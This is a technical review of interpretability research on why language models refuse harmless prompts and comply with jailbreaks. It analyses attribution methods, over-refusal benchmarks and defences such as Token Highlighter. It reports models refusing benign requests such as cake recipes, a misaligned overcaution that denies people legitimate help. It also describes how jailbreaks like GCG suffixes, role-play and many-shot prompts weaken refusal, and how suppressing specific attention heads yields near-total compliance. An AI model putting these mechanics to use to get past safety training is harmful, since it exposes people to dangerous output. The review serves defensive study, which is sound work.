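In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated prompts that models were likely to refuse by mistake, then computed attribution maps for them. Their program has GPT-4o rewrite a prompt, discards versions that GPT-4o judges unsafe, and keeps those that Llama-3.1-8B refuses most readily and confidently. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65% of the 582 prompts in the resulting test set, and Claude 3.5 refused 74%. Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 14% of the prompts in any of eight other test sets. Three annotators rated about 93% of the new prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe, so a few of the refusals may have been justified.

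Wu and colleagues made the maps from gradient norms and paired each refused prompt with a hand-edited version that the model answered. One prompt was a request for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour. The norms were highest on those two words. After Wu and colleagues changed them to "bold" and "burst", the model answered, and the norms were highest on words like "recipe" and "cake". In other examples, they changed "overpower someone with spiciness" to "impress someone", and "bomb the test" to "fail the test".

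The edits show that changing the wording reduced refusal, whereas the norm is unsigned and so doesn't show the direction of the effect. But the cake example changes two words at once, so it doesn't show whether changing either one alone would have been enough. The examples are also hand-picked, and nobody edited a low-scoring word in the same prompts to see whether that would have reduced refusal too.

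Wu and colleagues collected the three highest-scoring tokens from every prompt in the test set. "Manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" were among the most prominent. This result is partly circular, because some of GPT-4o's rewriting instructions were to add violent, prejudiced or otherwise sensitive words. A search that adds such words and keeps the prompts the model refuses will make those words common in the test set. Wu and colleagues also produced the maps using a safety-oriented system prompt, which they added to get more refusals and clearer signals. If Shi and colleagues are right about such system prompts, this one would itself make alarming words more prominent.

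The same program produced 3,000 training examples. Fine-tuning on these examples, without the maps, reduced over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 11% to 6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 2% with preference training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 94% to 96% with ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 89% with preference training.

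### Matching the highlights to annotated words

None of these maps came with reference labels to check them against. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides such labels in the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, where each prompt has a "Focus" label that lists the words likely to cause a refusal. The benchmark contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, including homonyms, figures of speech, historical events, role play and questions about fictional characters' private details. Language models drafted the prompts, and the researchers filtered and corrected them. For some types, the unsafe prompts are small edits of safe ones, as when "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes "strangle a person".

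Yuan and colleagues tested four models on the benchmark and graded the answers by hand. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama-3.3-70B 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder about 21% and Qwen2-VL about 27% (their text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but the figures for the separate prompt types don't support it). None of the four refused any of the 25 requests for definitions and basic facts, such as one about the chemical composition of sarin gas, so an alarming word is evidently not enough to make these models refuse. DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as Harry Potter's social security number.

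A companion benchmark places 600 prompts in 30 multi-turn scenarios, such as a magical world or a translation lesson, where each prompt is safe in context. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% over the first five turns to 56% over all twenty. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's own earlier answers, which stay in the context and drift away from the scenario. An attribution map of only the latest prompt would miss that influence.

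They compared three attribution methods with the Focus labels on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | How it scores a token | Match with annotated words |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Averages the token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients along a path from a baseline | 0.76 |
| Token ablation | Masks the token and measures the change in output | 0.71 |

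These figures measure plausibility, because the labels record which words people expected to cause refusal. Ablation had the lowest match, and it is the only one of the three methods that scores a token purely by the effect of masking that token alone. The labelled words may not always be the ones whose removal matters most. The low match could also come from prompts with two alarming words, where masking one leaves the other to trigger the refusal.

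The ranking of the methods is uncertain too. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the safe prompts, which leaves about 29 refusals. If the comparison covered only those refusals, the gap between SHAP and integrated gradients is about two prompts. If it also covered prompts that the model answered, many of the maps were for refusals that never happened. Yuan and colleagues computed integrated gradients with the Captum library but don't report the baseline or the target, either of which can change the scores a great deal.

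### Acting on the highlighted words

Yuan and colleagues went on to use the highlighted words to reduce over-refusal. They chose SHAP for this because of its higher match, so the results below are not evidence for gradient scores. They tried three interventions:

- **Ignore-word instruction.** The prompt tells the model to ignore the flagged word.
- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites the request to avoid the flagged words while keeping its intent.
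- **Attention steering.** The program reduces the attention that the model pays to the flagged tokens and slightly suppresses their influence on the output.

The table gives the percentage of prompts with which each model complied, with safe prompts before the slash and unsafe ones after it.

| Model | No mitigation | Ignore-word instruction | Rephrasing | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
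| Llama-2-7B | 94.0 / 39.0 | 95.4 / 40.5 | 97.9 / 43.2 | 96.8 / 50.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8 / 28.5 | 92.1 / 30.5 | 97.5 / 32.0 | 96.4 / 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4 / 65.0 | 91.5 / 68.5 | 96.8 / 68.0 | 93.6 / 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6 / 68.5 | 93.0 / 71.0 | 98.7 / 70.0 | 96.0 / 71.5 |

Every intervention raised compliance with safe prompts in every model, but also raised compliance with unsafe prompts. The worst case was attention steering on Llama-2-13B, where compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 28.5% to 44.0%. The model answered about 33 more safe requests and 37 more unsafe ones. With rephrasing, the same model answered about 36 more safe requests and about 8 more unsafe ones. A likely reason is that a rewrite that keeps the intent of "strangle a person" still describes an attack, while steering reduces the influence of "strangle" and leaves the model with less information about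 what the user wants.

Yuan and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as better balanced than the older models. Its unsafe compliance rate rose by only 1.5 to 3 points, but it started at 68.5%. The rate for Llama-3-8B, which is only slightly older, rose by 13.5 points under attention steering.

The experiment has no control in which the program flags the wrong words. Rephrasing might help simply because a second model turns an odd request into a clear one, whichever word it avoids. The gains are therefore weak evidence that SHAP found the real triggers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrongly flagged word can make an intervention useless or harmful. They also warn that people could misuse these methods to get around safety checks, and recommend matching the strength of an intervention to the risks of the application.

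### How training ties words to refusal

Two papers from 2026 study where the sensitivity comes from by changing the training data, which is more direct than scoring tokens in a finished model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the statement, the rationale or both.

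Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on both parts and with 71% after training on rationales alone. Safety fell only slightly, as compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

To see which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim replaced one token's embedding at a time with an average embedding for whitespace. They measured the change in the entropy of the model's first output token,

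$$\Delta H = H(\tilde p) - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v) ,$$

where $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the model's distributions over that token before and after the replacement. This is an intervention on the embedding and involves no gradient. They then inspected the results by hand and sorted the tokens that mattered most into meaningful, meaningless and risky ones.

| Training responses | Test set | Meaningful | Meaningless | Risky |
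|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | XSTest, safe prompts (79) | 78 | 1 | 0 |
| Statement and rationale | XSTest, safe prompts (79) | 7 | 24 | 48 |
| Rationale only | OKTest (74) | 72 | 1 | 1 |
| Statement and rationale | OKTest (74) | 10 | 24 | 40 |

Shi and colleagues built OKTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The contrast is very large, but entropy measures how certain the model is about its first token, not whether it will refuse. Training on a stock statement teaches the model to begin many responses the same way, so replacing a risky word can greatly change that certainty. A model without a stock opening is less certain to begin with, so the replacement has less effect. Some of the contrast in the table may come from this difference rather than from differences in which words the models understand.

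A second experiment avoids the problem by measuring compliance. Kim and Kim picked five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of the model, one for each word. They added the refusal statement only to responses where the harmful request contained that version's word, about 51 of the 256. They tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word.

| Word tied to the refusal statement | Compliance on that word, rationale only | Compliance on that word, with the statement |
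|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

Compliance fell for the chosen word in all five cases. The effect for "money" is smaller than it looks, because compliance on those questions also fell to 42% in all four versions that tied the statement to a different word. For "kill", the drop is three questions out of 50. Still, the five drops are good evidence that refusal statements can tie refusal to a word, and the researchers knew which word they had chosen.

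Stock wording can also lower compliance with harmless requests even when it contains no refusal language. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% with fifteen different phrasings of the refusal statement, compared with 39% with a single phrasing. Any fixed opening seems to make it easier for the model to link one output to whatever surface features the harmful requests share.

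Those shared features need not sound harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training request after the explicitly harmful part is removed. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video". Safety training pairs these phrases with refusals, just as it does the harmful ones.

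Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests as harmless ones, keeping as much of the wording as possible. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% as the wording moved further from the original. The model still refused almost half of the loosest paraphrases, so it had learned something more general than exact phrases.

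They also report that the harmless queries a model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal activations than the ones it answered were. This adds limited evidence because they compared activations at the last token of the query, in the middle and later layers, where the model's state probably already reflects whether it is about to refuse. The model refused nearly all the triggers, so other refused queries would resemble them for that reason alone.

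The best evidence for the role of triggers is that training a model to answer harmless requests built from them reduces refusals. Xue and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests and answer about 22,000 general instructions. For a second model, they replaced the general instructions with just 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. The first model refused 57% of ordinary user queries and 96% of school maths problems, while the second refused 21% of the queries and 1% of the maths problems. The second model was slightly less safe, with harmful requests on one benchmark succeeding 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the first. Maths problems have little in common with requests for fake testimonials, so resemblance to triggers can't be the whole explanation. The first model may have learned to tell the two training sets apart by style and to refuse anything unlike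 the general instructions. The requests built from triggers would prevent this, because they differ from the harmful ones only in intent.

A correct attribution map can look wrong. If a model refuses a harmless request because of the phrase "can you help me create", a faithful map will highlight those words. A developer who expects to see "kill" highlighted may discard the map, and it would count as an error in a comparison with words annotated as alarming.

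### A vocabulary-wide fear lexicon

Zhang and colleagues scanned the model's vocabulary to build what they call a fear lexicon, which scores words by intervention rather than by gradient. They append each word to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, and the word's score is the average shift along their refusal direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score highest, and "bomb" is at the 97th percentile for Qwen3.5-4B.

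They tested the lexicon on prompts and words that were not used to build it. For Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered refusal by 16.5 points on average and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7, with a steady increase in between. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92, and in seven other models it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. No gradient score has done as well on refusals so far, but this test is easier because it adds words to the end of a prompt, as the scan did.

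An added word may also change the request. For example, a user who adds a sexual term to a gardening question has arguably asked for something different. When ten of the highest-scoring words made Qwen3.5-4B refuse harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals.

Replacing a word in its original prompt is a harder test and closer to what an analyst wants to know. Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring content word in each harmless prompt with a milder synonym. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points across the eight models, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word that the lexicon rated as inert. This comparison shows that the choice of word matters, and the mitigation experiments of Yuan and colleagues lacked such a control.

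Many of the synonyms were loose. GPT-6 Luna, which did not help write them, judged that only 33% of the edited prompts still asked for the same thing, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 53%. The headline figures therefore include some prompts whose meaning changed, but replacing the word still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points on the edits that both models accepted.

The lexicon is more useful for choosing which word to replace than for predicting how the replacement will affect refusal. The difference in score between a word and its substitute had almost no correlation with the change in refusal for that prompt (−0.05 to 0.16). Scores also depend on the prompts used for the scan. "Bomb" drops to the 70th percentile when the scan uses harmless prompts that the model normally answers, and the word rankings from the two scans correlate at only 0.32. Because a word's score is an average over one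 kind of prompt, an analyst explaining a particular refusal still has to test the word in that prompt.

Ordinary phrases can also influence refusal. In 57 harmless prompts, the most influential unit was a phrase like "what steps" or "without getting caught", and deleting it lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points. Deletion is a rougher test than substitution because it changes the request, but "what steps" is the kind of ordinary wording that Xue and colleagues' account predicts.

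The results also complicate the earlier explanation based on attention. At the start of its response, Qwen3.5-4B attended no more to a harmful word than to a neutral one in the same place. About 73% of the shift towards refusal came from the model's feed-forward blocks, mostly in the second half of the network, and only 1% came from attention heads attending directly to the word. Wu and colleagues had found information flow concentrated in the first 15 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that early layers determine the outcome. Both findings can be right because information flow contains only attention weights. It can show when other tokens attend to the harmful word, but not what feed-forward blocks later do with that information.

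### How far the keyword account goes

In a control experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without them. This gap is an upper bound on the words' effect because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. The weaker SmolLM2-1.7B refused 66% of harmful prompts with such words and 59% of those without them.

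This is hard to explain if the model refuses based on keywords alone, but it is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results. A plainly harmful request contains enough other reasons to refuse that an alarming word adds little, whereas in a borderline request the same word can determine whether the model refuses. Although Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the highest-scoring word lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, the word usually named the harm in those prompts, and for about a quarter of them no harmless synonym existed.

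The models' internal states also reflect context. On XSTest, "kill" was the most influential word in both the safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model's state at the start of its response separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher. A map that highlights "kill" in both "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" can therefore be correct for each prompt without showing why the model treats them differently. To find the reason, an analyst has to compare the scores on "person" and "Python process", but a list of the top-ranked tokens may omit those words.

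## Which parts of a prompt drive harmful compliance

When a model complies with a harmful request, the prompt usually still contains the words that name the harm. Either those words no longer influence the model, or they make refusal more likely as strongly as before but the rest of the text outweighs them. Weakening the surrounding text might restore refusal in both cases, but a detector that looks for the harmful words' effect on the model works only in the second.

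A jailbreak can lower a refusal score by weakening the harmful words' contribution or by adding text that offsets it. Signed token scores can distinguish the two if the analyst compares the same words with and without the surrounding text. Suppose the harmful words in a plain request add 3 to the refusal score and the other words subtract 1, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. An attack could bring the total down to −0.5 by cutting the harmful words' contribution to 0.5, or by leaving it at 3 and adding text that brings the other words' contribution to −3.5.

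Many studies instead report shares of attribution, which ignore signs and so can't distinguish an attack that weakens the harmful words from one that outweighs them. The harmful words' share is 75% (3 out of 4) in the plain request. It falls to 33% if the attack weakens them and to 46% if the attack outweighs them, even though in the second case they push towards refusal as strongly as before.

### Instruction words against harmful words

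*First Token Matters* compares reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The prompts are harmful requests from JailbreakBench with no jailbreak text around them. The attribution scores are integrated gradients of the logit of "Okay" minus the logit of "Sorry" for the reasoning models, and of "Sorry" minus "Okay" for the instruction-tuned models.

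The analysis sorts prompt tokens into structural ones, such as "Write" or a line break, and harmful ones, such as "bomb". It then computes two measures from the scores $S$:

$$\eta = \frac{\max S_{\text{structural}}}{\max S_{\text{harmful}}}, \qquad R_{\text{harm}} = \text{rank of the highest-scoring harmful token} .$$

If "Write" scores 6, "tutorial" 4, "detailed" 3 and "bomb" 2, then $\eta$ is 3 and $R_{\text{harm}}$ is 4. The table gives the average of each, with requests grouped by whether the reasoning model eventually refused.

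| Requests | Model type | $\eta$ | $R_{\text{harm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model refused | Instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 5.32 |
| Reasoning model refused | Reasoning | 3.28 | 4.38 |
| Reasoning model complied | Instruction-tuned | 2.19 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning model complied | Reasoning | 3.50 | 3.72 |

Harmful tokens rank higher in the reasoning models than in the other models, but the gap in attribution between them and the top structural token is also larger. This can happen when a few structural tokens receive most of the attribution. *First Token Matters* concludes that the reasoning models detect the harmful words but prioritize the instruction, which would mean that the instruction outweighs them.

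The reversed targets make that conclusion doubtful. Reversing a target flips the sign of every integrated-gradients score, so a word that pushes towards "Sorry" scores positively in the instruction-tuned model and negatively in the reasoning model. The two measures are defined without absolute values. If the scores are signed, a harmful token near the top of the reasoning model's list promotes "Okay", which is nearly the opposite of detecting a risk. If they are unsigned, the comparison is fair, but neither measure shows whether the harmful words push towards "Sorry" or "Okay".

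"Okay" is also a poor sign of compliance in these models. In samples from two of them, the vast majority of responses began with "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in refusal. This probably explains why $\eta$ differs so little between requests that the reasoning model refused (3.28) and those it answered (3.50). It differs much more between the two types of model, so it seems to reflect how a reasoning model begins its reasoning more than whether the model will comply. *First Token Matters* does not state the baseline, prompt count or model pair for these averages, and a few prompts with harmful scores near zero could inflate an average of ratios.

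The interventions in *First Token Matters* change the start of the response. Forcing the response to begin with "Safety" cut the success rate of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B reasoning model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B one. This is good evidence that the first token matters, but it doesn't test the scores of the prompt tokens, because nobody deleted or replaced a structural word in the prompt to see whether the model would then refuse. All the forced openings mentioned safety, so they may have worked by reminding the model of safety rather than by displacing "Okay".

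Other measurements partly support the idea that the reasoning models still detect harm in a prompt. While these models processed harmful prompts, their activations along a set of refusal directions partly matched those of the instruction-tuned models, then dropped at the first generated token. However, the 8B model's activations also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, so part of the effect may come from switching into reasoning.

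### Shares for added text

In *JailNewsBench*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) tested nine models on requests to turn real news into fake news. An attacked prompt has three parts: the original instruction, a jailbreak instruction (such as a role to play or a claim that the task is research), and the news article. They applied integrated gradients to a judge model's harmfulness score, giving the zero vector as an example baseline. They then took absolute values, kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each part, and scaled the totals to sum to 1. They don't say how many prompts they analyzed this way.

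The table shows these shares next to the attack success rates from the main results. An attack counts as successful if the judges did not count the response as a refusal.

| Model | Original instruction | Jailbreak instruction | News article | Success without jailbreak | Success with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 49.8% | 77.6% |
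| Claude 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 47.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 64.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 67.5% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 60.6% | 78.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 65.8% | 85.2% |

Kaneko and colleagues observe that models with larger jailbreak shares tend to have higher success rates, and conclude that the jailbreak instruction is crucial to the attack. Across the nine models, the correlation between jailbreak share and success rate is 0.55 using the success rates in the table. It is 0.91 using those in a separate breakdown by type of attack, mainly because the breakdown lists success rates of about 90% for Qwen3-30B and about 88% for Llama3-70B, roughly ten points above the main results.

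Both correlations depend on the contrast between closed and open models. The three closed models have the smallest jailbreak shares and the lowest success rates. Among the six open models, the correlation is 0.44 using the breakdown and −0.69 using the main results, so even its sign is uncertain. The same problem affects the second claim, that a larger share for the original instruction goes with more harmful articles. Among the closed models, Gemini 2.5 wrote the most harmful articles and had the smallest share for the original instruction.

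A stable correlation across models wouldn't show that the jailbreak text causes compliance in any one of them. Closed and open models differ in size, safety training and writing style, and any of these could affect both correlated measures. Better evidence would come from comparing successful and failed prompts within one model, or from removing the jailbreak text and measuring the change.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran the original instruction alone, so the benchmark already contains the removal test. In the main results, adding the jailbreak instruction raised success by 24 to 29 points in the closed models and by 16 to 19 points in the open ones. The correlation between this gain and the jailbreak share is −0.90, or −0.41 with the rates from the breakdown. Success rates had more room to rise in the closed models because those models refused more of the original requests. Even so, if the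 jailbreak share measured the effect of the jailbreak text, it should not be smallest where adding that text has some of its largest effects.

The choice of target may explain the mismatch. The gradient passes through the judge but not through the model that wrote the article, so the scores measure how much the judge's rating of a fixed article depends on the prompt's wording, not how the prompt led the model to write that article. A target that averages the rating over the model's possible responses would include that effect.

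It is also unclear which judge they computed gradients through. Their benchmark judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, whose weights are not public, and the judge prompts they print don't contain the jailbreak instruction. Text that a judge never receives has a gradient of zero, so the attribution must have used a different setup.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) also computed shares, but for text that the defender adds. Their detector puts a harmless sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and flags the prompt if the model's confidence in its first token is low. To explain why the sentence helps, they measured its share of gradient saliency, which uses the plain gradient and needs no baseline, for Vicuna 7B's first token. The share was larger on harmless prompts than on jailbreak prompts, though the difference was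 smaller when they averaged over the first five or ten tokens. They infer that jailbreak text draws the model's focus away from the added sentence.

Prompt length could produce some of this difference. With $m$ tokens in the added sentence and $q$ in the user's prompt, they multiply the sentence's share by $\sqrt{(m+q)/m}$ to correct for length. If every token had equal saliency, the share would be $m/(m+q)$ and the corrected score would be

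$$\frac{m}{m+q}\sqrt{\frac{m+q}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+q}} ,$$

which still falls as the prompt gets longer. A six-token sentence would score 0.45 before a 24-token prompt and 0.14 before a 294-token one. Chen and colleagues drew their harmless prompts at random and did not match them to the jailbreaks for length. Attacks that build a scene or explain a cipher are often far longer than an ordinary question.

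They did test the effect of adding the whole sentence. On AutoDAN jailbreaks, Vicuna 7B's raw first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.16, which means the model was usually more confident on the jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. Adding the sentence raised the AUROC to 0.79, so it clearly affects jailbreaks and harmless prompts differently, whether or not the saliency scores are reliable. But first-token confidence doesn't measure compliance, and the analysis doesn't separate the harmful request from the jailbreak text around it, so it can't show how the sentence changed the influence of the harmful words.

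### What happens to the harmful words

The most direct attempt to separate the request from the attack text doesn't use gradients. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, split the output of individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started from about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. This left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. For each head, the contribution of token $k$ is

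$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r - \mu}{\sigma} ,$$

where $A_k$ is the attention that the end of the instruction pays to the token, $v_k$ is the vector that the head reads from it, and $r$ is the refusal direction translated into that head's terms. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts and play a role similar to a baseline. The contributions add up to the head's total, so the analyst can sum them separately over the harmful request and the attack template.

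About 20 heads in each model contributed less to refusal under attack, and a similar number contributed more. The harmful request explained little of the difference, since its median contribution was within ±0.15 in both groups. The template's median contribution was about −1.5 in the first group and +1.5 in the second.

Some of this pattern follows from how Yin and colleagues chose the heads. They grouped them by whether the total, which is the sum of the two parts, fell or rose, so at least one part had to differ between the groups. The informative finding is that the template accounts for nearly all of the difference.

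In this result, the harmful words may have lost influence as well as being outweighed. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a long template can take attention away from the request. Suppose the harmful words have a value of 2 and receive 60% of a head's attention in a plain request, so they contribute 1.2. If a template cuts their share of attention to 5%, their contribution falls to 0.1, even though their value is still 2. Checking whether this happened would require the same words' contributions in the plain requests as well.

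Yin and colleagues tested the role of the heads by pushing the output of those that weakened under attack away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for random heads. Suppressing these heads is enough to cause compliance. Restoring them during a real attack would show whether attacks depend on them, and deleting template words would test the token scores.

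They conclude that attacks bypass the model's internal signs of harm without erasing them. In the middle layers, the average strength of the heads' activity along the refusal direction was 44% lower under attack than on plain requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. Much of the signal survived, but the heads that became more active got their extra activity from the template rather than the request, so the surviving signal may partly be a response to text that looks like an attack. Their one worked example supports their conclusion better. In a role-play prompt that is set in a magical realm and asks for a copyrighted film script, "script" and "movie" raised a harm score in all three models shown, while "magical realm" and "uninhibited" had weak or negative effects.

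For optimised suffixes, there is more evidence that the request itself loses influence. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) measured how much each part of a prompt contributes to the template tokens just before the response, using 30 harmful instructions and six kinds of suffix. In one comparison, a successful optimised suffix dominated these tokens after layer 15, while the instruction's influence had been fading since about layer 7. A random suffix that failed to jailbreak the model did not dominate them. Work on "attention slipping", in which a model's attention to the harmful words falls during an attack, also suggests that the request loses influence.

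Words that fade in later layers may still matter, because earlier layers may already have passed on their effect. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for small sets of internal changes that make a jailbroken model refuse. In the early-middle layers, the tokens it selects are not strongly concentrated in any part of the prompt. In the middle layers, the selection shifts towards the template tokens after the instruction. By then the model may have copied information about the request to those tokens, so it would no longer need to attend to the request itself. A gradient taken at the prompt's embeddings doesn't miss these earlier effects, because it covers every route from a word to the output.

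In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) multiplied gradients inside Llama-2-7B-Chat by the activations of its internal features. They found no association between the suppression of safety features and whether an attack succeeded. But only 4 of their 30 attacks succeeded, and they measured suppression relative to harmless prompts, such as a request for a cake recipe, which are unlikely to activate safety features anyway. Switching off the top three features stopped none of the four successful attacks.

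These studies broadly agree that text other than the harmful words strongly affects whether the model complies, but they differ on what happens to the harmful words. The token rankings in *First Token Matters* suggest that other text outweighs the harmful words, the suffix results suggest that the harmful words lose influence, and the attention-head results are compatible with both. None of the gradient-based studies compares signed scores for the same harmful words in a refused request and in its successful jailbreak version. The 554 pairs that Yin and colleagues collected would suit that test, with a contrastive target built from the openings each model uses.

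## Token Highlighter: finding and weakening the tokens that favour compliance

Hu and colleagues devised the affirmation loss for Token Highlighter, a defence that tries to restore refusal by weakening the parts of a prompt that favour compliance. It scores every token in the prompt with a gradient, shrinks the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens and has the model answer the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues also tried shrinking randomly chosen tokens, so their results give a rough measure of how much attribution adds beyond simply disturbing the prompt.

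### The algorithm

The method has two settings. The highlight share $\alpha$ is the fraction of tokens to weaken, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the factor that multiplies their embeddings. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the steps are:

1. Run the model forward on the prompt followed by the agreeing sentence and compute the affirmation loss.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss at each embedding, and take the length of each gradient as that token's score.
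3. Put the $\alpha n$ tokens with the highest scores in a critical set $Q$.
4. Multiply the embeddings of the tokens in $Q$ by $\beta$ and leave the others unchanged.
5. Generate the response from the altered embeddings $e'_i$.

$$e'_i = \begin{cases} \beta\, e_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in } Q \\ e_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hu and colleagues call the fourth step soft removal. They chose it over deletion because earlier studies found that deleting tokens stops attacks but makes answers to harmless prompts considerably worse. They equate $\beta = 0$ with deletion, although a token with a zero embedding still takes up a position in the sequence.

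Models of the Llama family rescale each token's vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. This largely cancels the factor $\beta$ in the first layer, so shrinking an embedding is a milder change than it appears. The factor still has an effect because each layer adds its output to the vector as it was before this rescaling. After the first layer, the shrunken embedding makes up a smaller part of that sum than the original embedding would.

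Token Highlighter adds one forward and one backward pass. It does not check whether a prompt is an attack, so it alters every prompt. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it weakens a quarter of the tokens even in a harmless request, such as one for a recipe.

### A worked example

This example uses the harmless prompt "How do I make fresh apple juice?", split into eight tokens, with each embedding simplified to two coordinates. The table shows invented gradients of the log-probability of the agreeing sentence, so a token with a positive gradient times input makes agreement more likely.

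| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How | (2, 1) | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| do | (1, 1) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| I | (1, 0) | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| make | (1, 2) | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| fresh | (2, 0) | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| apple | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| juice | (0, 2) | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
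| ? | (1, 2) | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 | −0.40 |

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the method selects the two tokens with the largest norms, "How" and "?". With $\beta = 0.3$, their embeddings become (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Each has moved by −0.7 times itself, so the linear estimate of the change in the log-probability is

$$-0.7 \times (1.00 - 0.40) = -0.42 ,$$

which makes the agreeing sentence about two thirds as likely as before. Shrinking "How" alone would have made it half as likely. The question mark was holding agreement down, so weakening it undid part of the effect.

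The norm selects the question mark anyway because it measures how much the target would change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction. Soft removal only moves the embedding towards zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of that move. That score would have selected "How" and "juice", and weakening those two tokens would cut the probability to about 36% of its original value. These are linear estimates for a large change, so the real effects could be quite different. Hu and colleagues don't report trying gradient times input.

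### Results on two models from 2023

Hu and colleagues turned each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, into jailbreak prompts with six attacks. GCG, from Zou and colleagues, searches for a suffix to add to the request, and AutoDAN uses optimisation to produce readable prose. In PAIR and TAP, one language model rewrites the request over several rounds while another rates the results. AIM is a role-play template written by hand. Manyshot places 32 invented exchanges before the request, and Hu and colleagues strengthened it by putting GCG suffixes inside those exchanges.

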